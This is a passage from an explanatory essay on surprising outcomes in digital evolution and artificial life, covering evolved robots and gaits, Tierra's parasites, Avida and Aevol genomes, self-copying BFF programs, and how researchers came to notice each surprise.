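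Like the networks that ignored their food in Ellefsen's experiment, this organism exploited a pattern that the researchers had accidentally left in the environment, and both would fail without it. The organism had not evolved a general method for following trails. It was still a valid result for Grabowski's team, who wanted to see how memory use evolves, because counting steps requires memory. Ellefsen's team wanted to study how networks forget, but their networks stored nothing about the food.

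### Robots that spin toward the light

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots to drive to a light. Each robot had two wheels, two motors and two light sensors. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had described a simple design for such robots, in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. If the light is to the left, the left sensor receives more light and speeds up the right wheel, which turns the robot left. Watson and Ficici wanted to know whether evolution would produce this design.

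The evolved robots reached the light, but often in unexpected ways. Some backed into it, and others spun in loops that gradually drifted toward it.

A robot that drives in a perfect circle keeps returning to its starting point, but it can move toward a light by turning less tightly while heading toward it than while heading away. For example, if it follows a half-circle with a radius of 10 cm while heading toward the light and one with a radius of 8 cm while heading away, it moves 20 cm closer and then 16 cm back, a gain of 4 cm per full turn.

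Lehman and colleagues report that a very large share of possible genomes produces spinning, whereas only a tiny share produces Braitenberg's solution, which needs a delicate balance between the wheels. A random search is therefore much more likely to find some form of spinning, which small changes can then turn into effective light seeking.

Spinning was also the better design in some respects. It still worked at high motor speeds, where the classical robot could not correct its course quickly enough. It was less likely to get stuck in corners, and it tolerated hardware differences between robots.

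The method of evolution may help explain that tolerance. *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes a population of physical robots that reproduce with one another while doing their task. If control settings pass from one robot to another, selection favors settings that work on more than one body. Thompson's circuit, by contrast, evolved on a single chip.

### Walking without feet

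In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage. They planned to evolve thousands of different gaits in a simulator, so that a damaged robot could try some of them and keep one that still worked.

Thirty-six numbers controlled the robot's joints. Each could take 21 values, which allows about 4 × 10^47 controllers. The team classified gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). With six feet, this gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, which they called cells.

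The team used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate for each cell. It began with 400 random controllers and then repeated this loop:

1. Pick a stored controller at random and copy it.
2. Give each of the 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing to a random value.
3. Simulate the new controller for five seconds, recording how far the robot travels and how often each foot touches the ground.
4. Store the controller in the matching cell if the cell is empty or if the new controller travels farther than the one already there. Otherwise discard it.

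After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the archive held about 13,000 gaits.

In MAP-Elites, a new gait competes only with gaits in the same cell, meaning those with the same pattern of foot contact. The fastest gaits in the archive reached about 0.4 m/s, so a search for speed alone would soon discard one in which the robot shuffled along on its back at, say, 0.02 m/s. MAP-Elites keeps that gait until a faster one appears in its cell, and meanwhile mutated copies may improve on it or fill neighboring cells.

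Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) presents MAP-Elites as a way to show users what is possible as well as find good solutions. Cully and colleagues compared the algorithm with generating controllers at random. After 20 million simulations, MAP-Elites had filled about 13,000 cells with an average speed of 0.22 m/s, compared with about 8,600 cells and 0.06 m/s for random generation.

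One cell was for gaits in which none of the simulated robot's six feet touched the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought this cell would be impossible to fill, but MAP-Elites filled it. A video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement skipped the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position did not count against it.

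The video was useful evidence because a filled zero cell may not prove that the feet never touched the ground. If the program rounded each measurement to the nearest of the five values, a gait whose feet touched the ground 10% of the time would also go in that cell.

Lehman and colleagues describe the elbow walk only in simulation, but Cully and colleagues showed that other gaits from the archive worked on the physical robot. With one leg shortened by half, it walked at 0.24 m/s, compared with 0.04 m/s for a standard hand-designed gait. The elbow walk would have been harder to test because the robot estimated its speed with a depth camera mounted on top, which gave very inaccurate distances when the robot flipped over. The team set any reading below zero or above two meters to zero, so the system could have rejected an elbow walk that worked.

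A similar gait appeared on a simulated two-legged humanoid whose task is to move forward as fast as possible. *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) combined reinforcement learning with an archive much like Cully's, which classified gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground. In one fast gait from the archive, the humanoid jumped, with one foot on the ground 30% of the time and the other 22%.

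The usual version of this task ends a trial when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing and makes learning more stable. Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they wondered what would happen without this cutoff. They had assumed that a gait with no foot contact was unreachable. But when they removed the cutoff, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground.

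### A locked gripper and a dead motor

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find controllers that would make a robot arm move a small box on a table to as many different places as possible. With the resulting controllers, the arm could push the box around, pick it up and even throw it into a basket.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily, but MAP-Elites found a way to grip it anyway. The arm pushed the box toward its base, moved the gripper closer in, and swept the gripper quickly across the table. The impact with the box forced the fingers open, and they held it firmly. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of places.

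In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to make a simulated arm called OSCAR-6 reach a point in midair. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that the change had disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly toward distant targets.

The arm still reached the target by repeatedly turning its elbow slowly away from it and then whipping the elbow back, which swung the whole robot a little way around each time. Friction presumably held the base still during the slow turn, and the momentum of the swinging forearm then dragged the base around. Without friction, moving the elbow out and back would leave the base where it started.

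### Signals that misled or stayed out of sight

Sara Mitri and her colleagues studied how communication evolves in groups of small wheeled robots, both real and simulated. The robots earned points for finding food and avoiding poison. Both were large red lights that a robot could tell apart only from close up. Each robot had a blue light that the others could see.

Under conditions expected to favor altruism, the robots evolved to signal where the food was, for example by lighting up after reaching it. When the robots competed, the researchers expected them to keep their lights off, since lighting up at the food would help rivals.

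Where other robots had come to treat blue light as a sign of food, some competing robots evolved to light up at the poison. In other experiments, robots still lit up at the food but drove behind it, which blocked the light from view. Lighting up at the poison lures competitors only while enough of them still approach blue lights, so it depends on other robots lighting up at the food.

The evidence for hiding is weaker, because Lehman and colleagues cite a personal communication for it. Robots might also end up behind the food for some other reason. One could test this by evolving competing robots without blue lights and seeing whether they still took up the same position.

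### From an alien face to a car

Picbreeder is a website where users evolve pictures by choosing which ones reproduce. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, was breeding variants of a picture that looked like an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now resembled the wheels of a car. He soon evolved a recognizable car.

Someone trying to breed a car would have had little reason to keep an alien face. This led Stanley to the idea of novelty search, which he later formalized with Lehman. Novelty search selects the candidates that differ most from earlier ones, rather than those that come closest to a goal. Batra and colleagues, whose search produced the hip-gliding humanoid, trace the family of algorithms they used to MAP-Elites and a variant of novelty search.

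Evolved designs have also surprised professionals. Designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table, but his system evolved several, and a table built from one of the designs stayed in use for nearly two decades. An entry of evolved images won an award in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming that accepted 35.5% of submissions.

### What separates a solution from an exploit?

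The two collections disagree about some of these cases. Lehman and colleagues list the elbow walk among "unexpected, yet valid, solutions", but they put the gripper and the OSCAR-6 arm under unintended debugging, together with Sims's swimmers. Dharna and colleagues call the humanoid's hip gliding an exploit and the elbow walk a similar one.

Testing whether a behavior depends on a bug works well for the swimmers, which got their energy from a numerical error, but less well for the OSCAR-6 arm and the humanoid. The arm had to overcome a bug and would have reached its targets more easily without it. Dharna and colleagues write that the humanoid exploited bugs in the physics engine, but their account of the gait describes no bugs, only a cutoff that the researchers had deliberately removed.

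The experimenter's purpose explains the labels better. Ecarlat and colleagues disabled the gripper to see what the arm could do without grasping, so an arm that grasped anyway spoiled the experiment. Cully's team wanted robots that keep working after damage. For them, a broken gripper that could still pick things up would have been a success. The same behavior can therefore count as either:

| Behavior | A purpose it serves | A purpose it defeats |
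|---|---|---|
| Forcing a locked gripper open | Recovering from damage | Studying what an arm can do without grasping |
| Walking on elbows | Collecting many ways to move | Carrying a camera upright |
| Gliding on hips | Exploring how a body can move | Learning to walk upright |
| Counting 127 steps | Showing that memory use can evolve | Following unfamiliar trails |

The elbow walk is arguably more valid than the grasp. Cully's team had included a cell for gaits with zero foot contact, so they had asked for such a gait, even if they didn't expect to find one. Ecarlat's team had asked only for the box to reach many places. They assumed that disabling the gripper would prevent grasping, so they didn't exclude it in the score.

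Whether a solution is valid depends on facts as well as on the experimenter's purpose. A real swimmer cannot draw energy from rounding errors, and GenProg's empty list does not contain the numbers that needed sorting. The gripper's behavior would be useless, even for recovering from damage, unless the fingers of a real disabled gripper would open under such a blow and then hold the box.

Surprising solutions are easier to judge when fixed rules define success completely. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol so unusual that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals now regard the move as reasonable. Hodjat's multiplexer was just as easy to judge, because the correct output for every input was known in advance. Walking has no such complete definition, and a robot's designers may discover what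 they meant by "walking" only when they see a gait they want to reject.

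## What evolved when no goal was set?

Researchers could call the elbow walk a solution or an exploit because they had set a goal for the robot. Open-ended evolution has no task to pass or fail.

Tierra, described in Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), is the best-known example. Ray wanted to create a parallel to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 600 million years ago, rather than reproduce the origin of life. He therefore wrote the first organism by hand and left the rest to mutation and competition.

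### How a Tierra organism copies itself

Tierra simulates a computer with its own machine language of 32 instructions. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. Each organism occupies a block of this memory and has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns. The first organism, the ancestor, is 80 instructions long. Ray originally wrote it to debug the simulator. It works like this:

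1. It finds its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls a copy procedure, which copies its instructions one by one into the new block.
4. It divides. The copy gets its own processor, and the parent returns to step 2.

Ray expected an ordinary machine language to be too brittle for evolution, because almost any random change breaks a program. Such languages usually refer to places in memory by number, so a small error sends the processor somewhere useless. Tierra uses templates instead, an idea Ray took from the way molecules recognize each other by shape. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing except stand for 0 and 1, and a row of them forms a template. A call followed by 0011 sends the processor to the nearest 1100, the opposite pattern, if there is one within a set limit, generally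 200 to 400 instructions. In the ancestor, 1111 marks the beginning, 1110 the end and 1100 the copy procedure.

Tierra flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about 3 to 8% of the ancestor's offspring carry a copying error. It also flips random bits elsewhere in memory and occasionally carries out an instruction slightly wrong.

Once organisms fill 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts removing them from the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom. An organism that causes an error, for example by calling a template that isn't there, moves up a place, so old and faulty organisms tend to be removed first.

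An organism can write only in its own blocks of memory, but it can read and run code anywhere.

### Parasites, resistance and cheaters

Flipping one bit in the ancestor's instruction 42 changes the copy procedure's marker from 1100 to 1110, the marker for the end of the organism. An organism born with this error measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring has only the first 45 instructions and no copy procedure.

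This offspring cannot reproduce on its own. But when it calls 1100, the search continues into neighboring memory, and if an ancestor is close enough, the offspring's processor runs the ancestor's copy procedure. Because that processor holds the offspring's address and length, the procedure copies the offspring. The offspring is now a parasite, with only 45 instructions to copy instead of the ancestor's 80.

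Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray saved the organisms that evolved and later tested them against each other. These are the main ones:

| Length | What it does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor: copies itself with its own code | Fills the memory |
| 45 | Parasite: runs a neighbor's copy procedure | Coexists with the ancestor |
| 79 | Resists the 45-instruction parasite | The parasite soon dies out |
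| 51 | Parasite descended from the 45 | Coexists with the resistant 79 |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite: takes over parasites' processors | Drives parasites to extinction |
| 61 | Social organism: copies itself only next to similar neighbors | Dominates after the parasites have gone |
| 27 | Cheater: captures processors passing between social organisms | Invades the social population |

The populations of the ancestor and the 45-instruction parasite rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey. When hosts became rare, most parasites were too far from one to use its copy procedure. Their calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered.

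Ray doesn't explain how the 79-instruction organism resisted the parasite. Lehman and colleagues describe a race in which a parasite needs a template that matches its host's and a host escapes by changing its own. Ray tested fifteen 51-instruction parasites against the resistant organism, and only one could live with it.

The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, and two changes let it take over a parasite's processor. When the parasite's processor runs the hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the procedure sends it into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of back to the parasite. That loop measures the hyper-parasite again after every copy, which overwrites the address and length in the parasite's processor. From then on, the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

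With the parasites gone, the population consisted of close relatives. Next came 61-instruction organisms that jumped to a template at the end of a genome instead of the beginning. This worked only if a similar organism lay just before them in memory, because the processor then landed at the end of the neighbor's genome and ran on into their own. Ray thought this arrangement spread because it allowed shorter templates and so a shorter genome. The arrangement also left a gap between neighbors, where a 27-instruction cheater could take over the processor as it passed.

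This sequence took about a billion instructions, or roughly 17 hours on the larger computers Ray used, which ran about a million instructions a minute. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

Organisms also became more efficient. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a 22-instruction organism that copies itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. Another organism, found after 15 billion instructions had run, copied three instructions in each pass through its copy loop. This technique, called loop unrolling, saves time because the program checks less often whether it has finished. The organism took 18 steps to copy three instructions, and the ancestor took 30.

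Ray set no goal, but his rule for dividing processor time affected which genome lengths were favored. If every organism gets the same amount of time per turn, short genomes have an advantage. In other runs he made the time proportional to genome length, which removes this advantage. Genomes in those runs stayed near 80 instructions long while the population executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then grew to lengths of 400 to 800 within another one or two million.

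### The genome that copied itself twice

Avida, the system in which Ofria's organisms evolved to stop replicating during a test, also starts from a handwritten ancestor, usually 50 instructions long. In one set of experiments, some populations evolved genomes about twice that length.

Lehman and colleagues trace the doubling to the copy loop. In the ancestor, each pass copies one instruction and then checks whether it was the last one in the genome. If a mutation adds a second copy instruction to the loop, the check happens only after every two copies. That causes no trouble in a genome of even length. In a genome of odd length, the loop misses the end. Here is an invented genome of five instructions, with copying starting again from the beginning after the last one:

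| Pass | Instructions copied | Was the last one copied number 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | No |
| 2 | 3, 4 | No |
| 3 | 5, 1 | No |
| 4 | 2, 3 | No |
| 5 | 4, 5 | Yes |

The loop stops after ten copies, so the offspring contains the whole genome twice. Because the offspring's length is now even, its own loop stops in the right place and the genome does not double again.

The second copy instruction probably spread because it reduced the number of checks, as the unrolled loop did in Tierra. Genome duplication also occurs in biology, but nobody had designed Avida to allow it.

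### A complex function built from simpler ones

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to test Darwin's idea that complex features evolve through simpler intermediate ones. The complex feature was EQU, a logic function that takes two 32-bit numbers and outputs a third, with a 1 wherever their bits agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For the four-bit numbers 1100 and 1010, the output would be 1001.

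Avida's language has only one logic instruction, nand, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, along with instructions that move numbers around. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. As a reward, they sped up any organism that performed one of nine functions, by a factor of 2 for the easiest and 32 for EQU.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The lineages that evolved it went through 51 to 721 genetic changes first, and the resulting programs used 17 to 43 instructions to perform it.

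When the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, although they tried out more genomes on average. But no particular simpler function was necessary. In environments where one or two of the simpler functions were not rewarded, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

The most surprising result was that a harmful mutation helped produce EQU. In one successful lineage, 45 of the 111 steps to EQU raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Two of the 18 cut fitness by more than half. The first slowed replication, and the next mutation repaired the damage. The second destroyed a simple function called NAND, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers took the organism that had EQU and reversed the mutation that had destroyed NAND, the organism lost EQU.

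The detour quadrupled the organism's reward overall. Losing NAND halved the reward. The next mutation multiplied it by 32 by producing EQU, but also divided it by 4 by removing another function, AND. The lineage was also lucky, because only two organisms ever carried the first mutation without the second.

The summary by Lehman and colleagues reports that fitness fell by half "in two cases". Both losses were in the same lineage, rather than in separate populations, and only one was necessary for EQU. Across all 23 populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful in five, and in three of those EQU depended on it.

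Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps to be useful. That is a fair defense of the experiment as a test of Darwin's idea, but it also means that the researchers had set a series of goals and left the route open.

### Genomes that survive copying

Robustness to mutation, which Ofria was studying in Avida, can evolve without any fitness function that mentions it. Several surprises came from this pressure.

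Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon built Aevol, an artificial life system with DNA-like genomes, to study the order of genes. Their clearest result, however, was that higher mutation rates led to smaller genomes, with both the genes and the non-coding parts shrinking. Lehman and colleagues explain that Aevol had reproduced Drake's rule, an observation about microbes, without being designed to. Existing theory predicted a limit on the length of the genes, but no model had predicted one for the non-coding parts.

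The reason is that large rearrangements, which delete or duplicate long stretches of the genome, make useless DNA a risk. A rearrangement that starts in useless DNA can still destroy a gene some distance away.

Programs evolved by genetic programming kept growing, although researchers could remove much of their code without changing what the programs did. This growth, called bloat, eventually made the searches very slow. The programs grew because useless code protects useful code, making a random change more likely to hit something that doesn't matter.

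A simple model, which comes from neither line of research, can account for both trends. Suppose a genome has 20 useful instructions and any amount of useless ones. The table shows the chance that a child still works under three kinds of mutation:

| Total length | One change per child, at a random place | Each instruction has a 1% chance of changing | Each instruction has a 0.1% chance of starting a rearrangement that ruins the genome |
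|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| 500 | 96% | 82% | 61% |

If each child undergoes a fixed number of changes, such as one swap of code between two parents, useless code helps. If each instruction can change independently, it makes no difference. If longer genomes undergo more rearrangements, useless code does harm. The last column also follows Drake's rule. At ten times the rearrangement rate, a genome of 50 instructions has the same 61% chance as the genome of 500, so the length a population can maintain is inversely proportional to the rate.

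Bloat has a second cost. Once most changes hit useless code, few of them alter the program's behavior, so improvements become rare.

Selection for short-term success can also shape mutation rates. Lehman and colleagues report that in a 2008 study by Clune and colleagues, populations able to adjust their own mutation rates evolved to stop mutating, which did them great harm in the long run. Many researchers had expected this ability to help populations adapt. If mutations ruin one in ten offspring of a lineage, then after 20 generations the lineage is only 12% as large as a rival that copies itself perfectly. It dies out before generation 500, when a helpful mutation would have appeared.

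Aevol also produced genes that selection could not easily remove. In one experiment, organisms could secrete a molecule that helped their neighbors, but making it lowered their own fitness. The researchers kept this penalty small until secretion had evolved, then increased it. Most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times.

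In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with essential genes. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, so GATTACAGA gives GAT, TAC, AGA from the first letter and ATT, ACA from the second. One stretch can therefore belong to two genes, and a mutation that stops secretion is then likely to destroy the essential gene too. Lehman and colleagues describe the burdensome secretion genes as hiding, a metaphor for the fact that organisms that lost them tended to die.

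### A fin and some muscles

Searches with a fitness function also produced features like those of living things. One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a tiny fin on its back that seemed to do nothing. The fin was the remains of a large block from early in the creature's evolution. Krcah's mutations could shrink and move body parts but never delete them, so the block had shrunk to the smallest allowed size and moved to where it hindered swimming least.

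Some of Cheney's soft robots evolved opposing groups of muscle and crawled like inchworms. Others had long legs stiffened by a bone-like material and galloped a little like horses. The arrangement of materials evolved, but Cheney's team had supplied the materials themselves: two kinds of muscle that contract in opposition, and a stiff and a soft support material.

### Starting without an ancestor

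Ray and the Avida researchers began with programs that could already copy themselves, whereas Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began with random ones in *Computational Life*. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, cut it in half and put the halves back. They used BFF, a language in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Code and data share the same space, so programs can overwrite themselves and their partners.

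In 40% of 1,000 runs, a program that copied itself over its partners took over the soup of programs within 16,000 rounds. Luck in the starting programs can't explain this, since only 3 of the 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs in which the researchers planted a working self-copier. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, so the team concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

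Two of the same researchers have since helped to revise that conclusion. In 2024 the team could detect self-copiers only after a takeover, when the soup suddenly became easy to compress. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, use a direct test that runs a program against random partners over five generations and checks how much of it survives. They could then count how many programs each method went through before finding a self-copier:

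| Source of the programs | Programs tested, on average |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Interacting programs, as in 2024 | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long. Copying between positions 64 bytes apart puts a byte in the same place in the other half of the pair.

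Interaction beats blind guessing at finding self-copiers by a factor of six, but guessing from a better mixture of bytes beats interaction. Interaction is still needed for a self-copier to spread, since programs that never interact cannot overwrite each other. The 2024 result that self-copiers appear without a designed ancestor still holds, but the explanation is now that short self-copiers are fairly common in this language, rather than that interaction is unusually powerful.

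Earlier experiments had produced similar results. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, with finding self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes even earlier computer experiments by Nils Barricelli, in which self-copying structures emerged from simple interacting elements.

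The choice of programming language affects whether self-copiers arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, and saw no self-copiers after billions of program runs. The language can support them, since one planted by the team could take over the soup. But the shortest self-copier the team managed to write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, which is probably too long to arise by chance.

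### Larger worlds and language models

More recent experiments give organisms richer abilities from the start. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents, each controlled by its own small neural network. The agents received no reward. They needed water, energy and a material called biomass, and an agent that collected enough could produce a mutated copy of itself.

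In a beach world, agents that wandered inland often could not find their way back to the water and died there, leaving their biomass on land. In one typical run where agents had no compass sense, this drained the sea of biomass and the population died out. When agents had a compass, some evolved to walk inland, feed on the remains and return. This behavior evolved in every run with a compass at the three largest world sizes.

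In another simulated world, agents that could see attacked less often than blind ones, but about 75% of their attacks killed. Blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too when they crowded together, so a high rate alone doesn't show that agents were hunting. The researchers had also built the attack action into the world, whereas Tierra had no instruction for using a neighbor's copy procedure.

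In *TerraLingua* (2026), a project by Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, the agents are language models. They live on a grid with limited energy and limited lifespans, and they can leave texts that outlast them. The researchers report cooperative norms, division of labor, attempts at governance, and families of texts that build on earlier ones.

These results are harder to interpret because language models learn from human writing, which is full of rules, committees and constitutions. An agent that proposes a voting procedure may be repeating something from that writing. Another language model interprets the logs, and it is likely to recognize the same patterns. The persistent texts are more informative, since the researchers attribute the different outcomes of their runs to particular innovations and ways of organizing.

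### Is surprise universal?

Lehman and colleagues suggest that evolutionary surprise "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems". How much these experiments support that depends on what people had put into them:

| System | What people supplied | What they did not write |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A self-copying ancestor, templates, the right to run a neighbor's code | Parasites, resistance, cheaters |
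| Avida, in the EQU experiment | A self-copying ancestor, a logic instruction, rewards for nine functions | The programs for EQU and the routes to them |
| BFF | Instructions for copying and looping, random pairing | The self-copying programs |
| Bejjani's worlds | Senses, and actions for eating, attacking and reproducing | When and where to use them |
| TerraLingua | Language models trained on human writing, lasting texts | The particular norms and texts |

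Tierra's parasites were only partly accidental. Ray wrote that the operating system and instruction set would determine whether organisms could become parasites or predators, and he chose to let organisms run each other's code. But the ancestor contained nothing parasitic, and one flipped bit started a sequence of adaptations that Ray had not designed.

There is weaker evidence on how many kinds of system would behave like this. Ray concluded that it seemed "rather easy to create life", since his first organism and first instruction set had worked, but he admitted in the same paper that this success left him unable to tell which features were essential. In the language SUBLEQ, self-copying programs have not arisen in any run so far. This is not strictly a counterexample, because evolution requires copying, but it shows that a system may never reach the stage to which the claim applies.

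The wording also makes the claim hard to refute, because if an evolving system never surprised anybody, one could say that it was not complex enough. Surprise depends on the observer as well as the system. A biologist watching Tierra sees parasites, while a programmer sees unrolled loops. Ray, an ecologist, noticed this about his own reports of familiar ecological patterns: "It seems that what we see is what we know." He expected the organisms' unfamiliar features to take longer to recognize.

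## How was each surprise noticed?

Ray recognized parasites in Tierra partly because he was an ecologist. In experiments where evolution was given a goal, a surprise also became known only when somebody saw it and thought it worth investigating. Lehman and colleagues often mention how this happened, usually in passing.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* contains 32 anecdotes by its own count, arranged under 27 headings, but doesn't number them. To sort them by how each surprise was noticed, this section defines a case as one experiment on one task that surprised its researchers. A rerun after a repair belongs to the same case, so Krcah's static towers and his somersaulting poles count as one. The three GenProg stories come from separate experiments, so they count as three. This gives 39 cases, though another reader might split or merge a few.

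The table covers the 19 cases for which Lehman and colleagues give at least a first sign. "Not stated" means they do not say.

| Case | First sign | What explained or confirmed it | What had failed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krcah's jumpers | Some were very tall and scored nearly ten times better | Watching them | The revised score |
| Deleted target files | Many perfect scores appeared suddenly | Inspecting the programs by hand | The scoring code |
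| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once | Checking the simulator | The simulator's force calculation |
| Ofria's Avida organisms | Replication rates began to rise again | Finding that the test inputs never changed | The isolated test |
| Step-counting organism | A perfect score that seemed impossible | Analyzing the organism | The researchers' estimate of the best possible result |
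| Elbow walk | A cell that should have stayed empty was full | Watching the video | The team's assumption about the cell |
| Ellefsen's networks | High scorers had almost no connections | Closer analysis | The score |
| Hodjat's multiplexer | Too few rules for the task | Testing every input, then reading the code | The team's estimate of the rules needed |
| Krcah's swimmer with a fin | A body part with no obvious function | Tracing the fin's evolution | Not stated |
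| Picbreeder car | Stanley saw that the eyes looked like wheels | Breeding the picture into a car | Not stated |
| OSCAR-6 arm | Evolution took five times as long | Watching the arm | Success at the task |
| Bloated programs | Programs grew until the search slowed to a crawl | Examining the code | Not stated |
| Thompson's circuit | It got worse when he disabled cells that seemed unconnected | Not stated | The score |
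| Costly secretion genes in Aevol | Some populations always kept them | Reading the genomes, then a lab meeting | The student's first interpretation |
| Seismic layouts | An expert rejected them | The expert's examination | The standard criterion |
| Stacked carbon atoms | Physicists objected | Not stated | The energy model |
| Doubled genomes in Avida | Reviewers pointed out two peaks in the data | Sorting the populations by genome length | The authors' own analysis |
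| Genome size in Aevol | A colleague's remark in a corridor | Comparison with Drake's rule and existing models | The student's first interpretation |
| Evolved art | A jury gave it an award | The award itself | Not stated |

Lehman and colleagues do not say what anyone noticed first in the other 20 cases. These are Sims's falling, swimming and jumping creatures, GenProg's empty lists and sleeping programs, the 23 m lens, the vibrating soft robots, the tic-tac-toe player, the wall-climbing robots in NERO, the Q\*bert players, the forced gripper, the two signaling experiments, the spinning light-seekers, Bentley's tables and some dance tunes he helped to evolve, the muscled soft robots, Tierra's ecology, the EQU experiment and the populations that stopped mutating. Some of the answers are easy to guess. For example, a tic-tac-toe opponent that crashes is hard to overlook.

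### What made people look

In six of the 19 cases, the first sign of the surprise came from a score or measurement that looked wrong. In four it came from something odd in the evolved design, in two from a slow run, and in two from a follow-up experiment. In the other five, it came from someone else, such as a reviewer or an expert.

Krcah, Moriarty and Miikkulainen, and Cully's team each explained a surprise by watching the evolved behavior, but something else had first given them a reason to watch. Without that reason, they might have looked much later or not at all.

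A number looks suspicious only to someone with a fairly definite expectation of what it should be. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, so near-perfect programs at the start looked wrong to him. Moriarty and Miikkulainen could compare their slow search with earlier runs. Without those runs, they might have thought the search was slow because the task was hard, since the disabled arm still reached its targets.

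A surprise is easiest to notice when a result exceeds an expected upper limit. The physicist Mario Krenn told Dharna and colleagues about a program he wrote in 2014 to assemble simulated optics experiments from standard laboratory parts. He wanted the experiments to produce photons with complex entanglement, a quantum link between particles. He allowed the program enough equipment for two photon pairs with three possible states each, and assumed that it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. When he came back a week later, it had found a state with ten, which his assumption ruled out. After a few days of discussion with his doctoral adviser, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn found that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he had not known about.

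The art exhibition was the only case in which researchers were testing for the result that surprised them. They submitted evolved images to see whether these could pass for good art, and their submission was among the 21.3% that won an award. In the other cases, researchers noticed the surprise while doing something else.

### Near misses

Krcah found that his revised jumping score had failed when he watched the creatures and saw them fall. From the scores alone, the revision would have looked like a great success, with creatures jumping nearly ten times higher than before. The same output showed that they were extremely tall, which may have reminded him of the earlier loophole.

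Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, wanted to know why some populations in Aevol kept their costly secretion genes. He read the genomes by hand and saw that these genes overlapped with essential ones. He had never heard of overlapping genes and thought the overlap was probably an uninteresting artifact of the software. When he presented his results at a lab meeting, colleagues told him that genes overlap in nature too, and that biologists do not fully understand how selection acts on overlapping genes. The work became a paper in 2013.

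Carole Knibbe came even closer to missing her result. Her doctoral project was about the order of genes, and none of its promising early results had held up statistically. One day she met the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor and told him that she had nothing interesting. Her only clear result was that the sizes of both the coding and non-coding parts of the genome depended on the mutation rate, which she thought was trivial. Duret disagreed: "The non-coding part also? But that's a scoop!"

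Knibbe was half right, since theory had predicted the effect only for the coding part of the genome. The conversation led to a new line of research and then to a more general mathematical model of genome size.

Lehman and colleagues advise regularly watching solutions, which would help with a case like Krcah's, where anyone who sees the creature can tell that it is falling. It would not have helped Frénoy or Knibbe, who had already seen their results but lacked a piece of background knowledge. Both were students who learned the value of their results by describing them to someone who knew the field better, which Knibbe did only because she happened to meet Duret.

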